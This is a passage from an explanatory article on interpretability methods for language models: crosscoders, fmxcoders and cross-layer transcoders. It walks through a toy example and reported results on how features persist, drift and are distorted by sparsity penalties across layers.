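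The experiments don't settle how to treat the first and last layers. Counting from 0, Poduval and colleagues selected layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B's 24 layers, and layers ranging from 2 to 26 of Gemma's 42. If the format changes sharply at the last layer, a linear map might capture that change better than a shared dictionary, but they did not include the last layer of either model.

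## What do dictionaries that span several layers at once add?

A ReSAE connects two layers with one linear map, which has to work for every feature. A crosscoder instead gives each latent its own direction at every layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders as a way to find features that persist across layers or that several layers build together.

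### One code, several decoders

A crosscoder reads a token's vectors from all L layers, h₁ to h_L, and turns them into a single sparse code f. It then reconstructs each layer from that code:

- encoder: f = ReLU(h₁·E₁ + … + h_L·E_L + b)
- decoder for layer l: ĥₗ = f·Dₗ + cₗ
- training loss: the sum of ‖hₗ − ĥₗ‖² over all layers, plus α times each latent's activation multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors

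A multi-layer SAE encodes every layer's vector separately, so a latent can be active at one layer and inactive at the next. A crosscoder latent has only one activation per token. Its decoder vectors determine how much it contributes to each layer, and in which direction.

Suppose a model has three layers and a stream of two numbers. A crosscoder has learned these two latents:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Decoder lengths |
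|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" decoder | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2, 2, 0 |
| "France" decoder | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0, 1, 3 |
| Reconstruction when both activations are 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | |

The decoder lengths suggest that "Paris" is present at layers 1 and 2 and gone by layer 3, while "France" appears at layer 2 and then grows. A single latent still represents "Paris", even though its direction turns by 90 degrees between layers 1 and 2. The latent's encoder can add a quarter of the first coordinate at layer 1 to a quarter of the second coordinate at layer 2, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

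Separate SAEs would need four latents for these two features. A multi-layer SAE could use just two, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the first would mean Paris at layer 1 and France at layers 2 and 3. The crosscoder avoids this confusion because it doesn't require a feature to have the same direction at every layer.

However, the crosscoder treats directions at different layers as one feature if they are active on the same tokens, which doesn't guarantee that they have the same meaning. If a model always adds "France" after it recognises "Paris", one latent's decoder could point towards "Paris" at layer 5 and "France" at layer 10. A change in a latent's decoder direction across layers can therefore be a sign of new content instead of the same content in a new format.

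### How far do directions drift?

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model, after rescaling each layer's activations. For most of the latents they sampled, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and shrank on either side. It often shrank gradually, and many latents had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers.

The directions were much more stable than chance would produce, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong. Some hardly turned, while others changed quickly throughout the model. Lindsey and colleagues present these results as preliminary, but the results are some of the most direct evidence on whether individual features keep their directions. They are consistent with layers sharing a format in part, but not with a residual stream that simply carries each feature forward,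 because the directions would then stay fixed.

MLPs may cause some of the drift. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. For latents with substantial decoders in both places, the two decoder directions were only weakly related on average. They suggest that MLPs pass on many features in a different direction. Here too, the change could be in content rather than format, since an MLP that reads "Paris" and writes "France" would give a similar result.

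### What a crosscoder costs

A crosscoder for all 12 layers of GPT-2 small has as many weights as twelve separate SAEs with as many latents each, and takes about as much computation to train. But researchers have only a twelfth as many latents to interpret.

In the 18-layer model, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, so the layers must contain a lot of redundant structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. It did far better when Lindsey and colleagues counted active latents over the whole model, because a feature that persists for 18 layers then counts once instead of 18 times.

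They also tried to save computation by restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed roughly linearly as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, and no width was clearly the best compromise between loss and computation. If the model had a few blocks of layers with separate sets of features, we might expect the benefit to level off once the window was as wide as a block.

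A less obvious drawback is that the code mixes information from different depths. Suppose a model represents "Paris" identically at layer 1 whether the text is about France or Texas, and distinguishes the two cities only at layer 3. A crosscoder could learn a separate latent for each city, both with decoders at layer 1. Layer 1 would then seem to distinguish the cities already, even though the encoder got this information from layer 3.

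A "weakly causal" crosscoder prevents this by letting each latent read from only one layer and reconstruct that layer and the later ones. In the 18-layer model, it used computation slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder, but its performance for a given number of latents lagged by a factor of three to four.

### Can decoder lengths mislead?

The penalty on decoder lengths can make a feature seem to be missing from a layer where it is weak. Suppose a feature has strength 4 at layer 5 and only 0.8 at layer 6. With the penalty, the training loss can be lowest when the decoder vector at layer 6 has length zero, so the feature appears to end at layer 5. An ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty can similarly keep a latent inactive when its feature is weak.

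*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with different latents in different places. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because one latent with two decoder vectors of length 2 incurs the same penalty as two latents with one such vector each.

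The researchers found both problems in crosscoders that compare two models instead of two layers. They trained one on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and 3,176 latents seemed to exist only in the chat model. When they rescaled these latents' chat directions to fit the base model's activations, most turned out to be present in the base model too.

A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK had much less of this problem. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of text and doesn't penalise decoder length. To check whether this crosscoder's chat-only latents mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's vector and ran the rest of the chat model. The half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. In the crosscoder with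 the length penalty, decoder lengths didn't identify the more important half.

These tests all use a single layer, so they don't establish how often the same thing happens between layers. But the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the decoders belong to models or layers, and the 18-layer crosscoder used the same kind of penalty, so the penalty may make some features look more local than they are. The crosscoder around an MLP divided its latents neatly into those found before the MLP, after it, or in both places, and Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can exaggerate this kind of pattern. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that latents exclusive to one model tend to activate often and on unrelated things, which is another reason for some caution about latents that seem exclusive.

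### Spreading latents over more layers

Decoder lengths can also make a latent look more spread out across layers than it is. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *fmxcoders* by comparing two scores, each of which divides a sum over layers by the largest value for any one layer. Norm coherence uses the decoder lengths, and functional coherence uses how much the latent's activation changes when the researchers set one layer's input to zero.

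The "Paris" latent in the toy crosscoder has a norm coherence of (2 + 2 + 0)/2 = 2. Removing layer 1 or layer 2 halves its activation, and removing layer 3 doesn't change it, so its functional coherence is also 2. An encoder that read only layer 1, with twice the weight, would produce the same activation, but functional coherence would drop to 1 while norm coherence stayed at 2.

In standard crosscoders trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of a possible 8, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. This shows that decoder lengths are a poor guide to where a latent gets its information. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span layers, which seems too strong. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer by design but can still describe a feature that persists through many.

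Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes two things. First, it computes the weight for coordinate j, latent i and layer l from three small matrices:

weight = trace(Aⱼ·Bᵢ·Cₗ)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A standard crosscoder learns each weight independently, but in the fmxcoder each latent uses the same matrix Bᵢ at every layer, and all latents share the layer matrices Cₗ. A training update at one layer therefore affects the others. During training, the fmxcoder also sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, but still has to reconstruct every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer's input, which penalises latents that rely on a single layer.

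Demou and colleagues tested how well latents identify classes of text, such as news topics and programming languages. The table gives the average F1, a measure of classification quality where 100 is perfect:

| Model | Ordinary SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised only | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
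| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation also accounts for the better reconstruction. In Gemma, the FVU fell from 0.22 with the standard crosscoder to 0.14 with either fmxcoder. That is close to the ordinary SAE's 0.13, which is a good result given that the crosscoders had to reconstruct eight layers with 64 active latents. The fmxcoders had as many weights as the standard crosscoders, so their advantage doesn't come from size.

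Masking lowered the F1 by 5 to 9 points, so the dictionaries whose latents drew on the most layers were not the best at classification. Only masking and factorisation together roughly doubled functional coherence. Dictionaries with both changes had 3 to 13 times as many latents that a language model judged to represent a meaning, such as US states or words of regret. The number judged to represent surface patterns, such as digits, also rose in three of the four models. Demou and colleagues trained each version once. They used only middle layers, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold across a model's full depth.

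### Shortening chains of repeated features

The dictionaries so far describe what the residual stream contains. A transcoder describes what an MLP does, by reading the MLP's input and predicting its output through a sparse code. In the cross-layer version used by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xₗ for the stream at layer l and yₗ for its MLP output:

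- latents at layer l: aₗ = JumpReLU(xₗ·Eₗ)
- predicted MLP output: ŷₗ = a₁·D₁,ₗ + a₂·D₂,ₗ + … + aₗ·Dₗ,ₗ

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix D₂,ₗ contains what the latents at layer 2 write to layer l, so a latent can write in a different direction at each layer.

Ameisen and colleagues use these latents to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached a particular prediction. The nodes are the prompt tokens, active latents, reconstruction errors and possible next tokens, and the arrows are their direct effects on each other. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders need a latent for each layer and an arrow between each pair, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one latent that writes to all those layers.

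Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 in graphs from a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in graphs from separate transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. In a representative pair of graphs for another prompt, the replacement score (the share of influence that reached the prediction without passing through a reconstruction error) was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate ones.

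But the shorter graph can leave out steps that the model takes. In the separate transcoders' graph, latents for Copenhagen activate a latent for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

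Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, built a small network whose computation they knew. Its first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents worked as a lookup table for the final result. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the second step.

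The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen's version treats all of a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector and penalises its length. If a latent writes with strength 1 to nine layers, that length is √9 = 3, whereas adding the nine lengths separately would give 9. Once an early latent is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there.

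Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers at every depth. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but with separate transcoders it was spread fairly evenly. We can't be sure which result is right without knowing what these models really compute. They suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, but a commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed.

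### One budget for all layers

If some layers are harder to describe than others, giving each the same number of active latents is wasteful. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. For each token, their method ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the top 360, instead of selecting ten at every layer. It ranks each latent by its activation multiplied by the length of its combined decoder vector.

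| Method | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.322 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 0.290 | 0.578 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.276 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.271 | 0.617 |

The comparison with Per-Layer TopK is the most informative because only the selection differs. Sharing the budget lowers the FVU by only about half a percentage point, but improves the replacement score more noticeably. The larger lead over JumpReLU is harder to interpret, since 41% of the JumpReLU latents had stopped activating and better tuning might have helped. Cross-Layer BatchTopK, which also shares its budget between tokens, reached 0.270 during training but got worse once fixed thresholds replaced the selection within each batch.

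With ten latents per layer, the FVU was about 0.05 to 0.12 in the first few layers, rose above 0.40 in layers 15 to 19 (counting from 1), and fell below 0.04 in the last layer. The shared budget largely follows this pattern. Most layers from 10 to 22 get 12 to 14 latents, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, and the last layer gets 0.9. The middle MLPs therefore seem hardest to describe with a few latents.

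When a dictionary spans several layers, the number of active latents is a less reliable guide to how much each layer computes than it is in a single-layer dictionary. Layer 3 has 13.8 active latents although its output is easy to reconstruct, as we would expect if early latents also write to later layers. The last layers need few latents of their own because latents from earlier layers write to them.

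Dictionaries that span layers use fewer latents, but they also need many weights. If each layer of a 36-layer model writes to itself and all later layers, the dictionary needs 666 decoder matrices. With 32,768 latents per layer and 4,096 numbers per vector, these matrices contain about 89 billion weights, roughly eleven times as many as Qwen3-8B has. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by decoding only the active latents, but they say the resources required still kept them from training larger versions.

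### What happens at the first and last layers?

None of these projects compares a dictionary for the whole model with one that leaves out the first and last layers. The fmxcoder experiments cover only the middle layers. The other dictionaries include the first and last layers, and they have a separate decoder for each layer, so a change of format at the last layer is no longer a reason to exclude it. The first and last layers could still be a poor fit if they share few features with the rest of the model.

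Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, then looked for groups of layers that tend to share latents. When they set the number of groups to four, one group covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the late layers. The middle layers formed one group for the smallest model and another for the two larger ones. This is some evidence that early and late layers have features of their own, which are more alike across model sizes than those in the middle. But the analysis relies on the lengths of decoder vectors, and the boundaries may depend on the choice of four groups.

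In Cross-Layer TopK, the shared budget improved the reconstruction of the first 27 layers compared with a fixed budget, but worsened it for all of the last nine. The largest improvement was at layer 1, where the FVU fell by 2.0 percentage points, and the largest decline was at layer 35, where it rose by 2.2 points. Reserving a few latents for each of the last nine layers would be a simple way to test whether their reconstruction can recover without losing the gains elsewhere.
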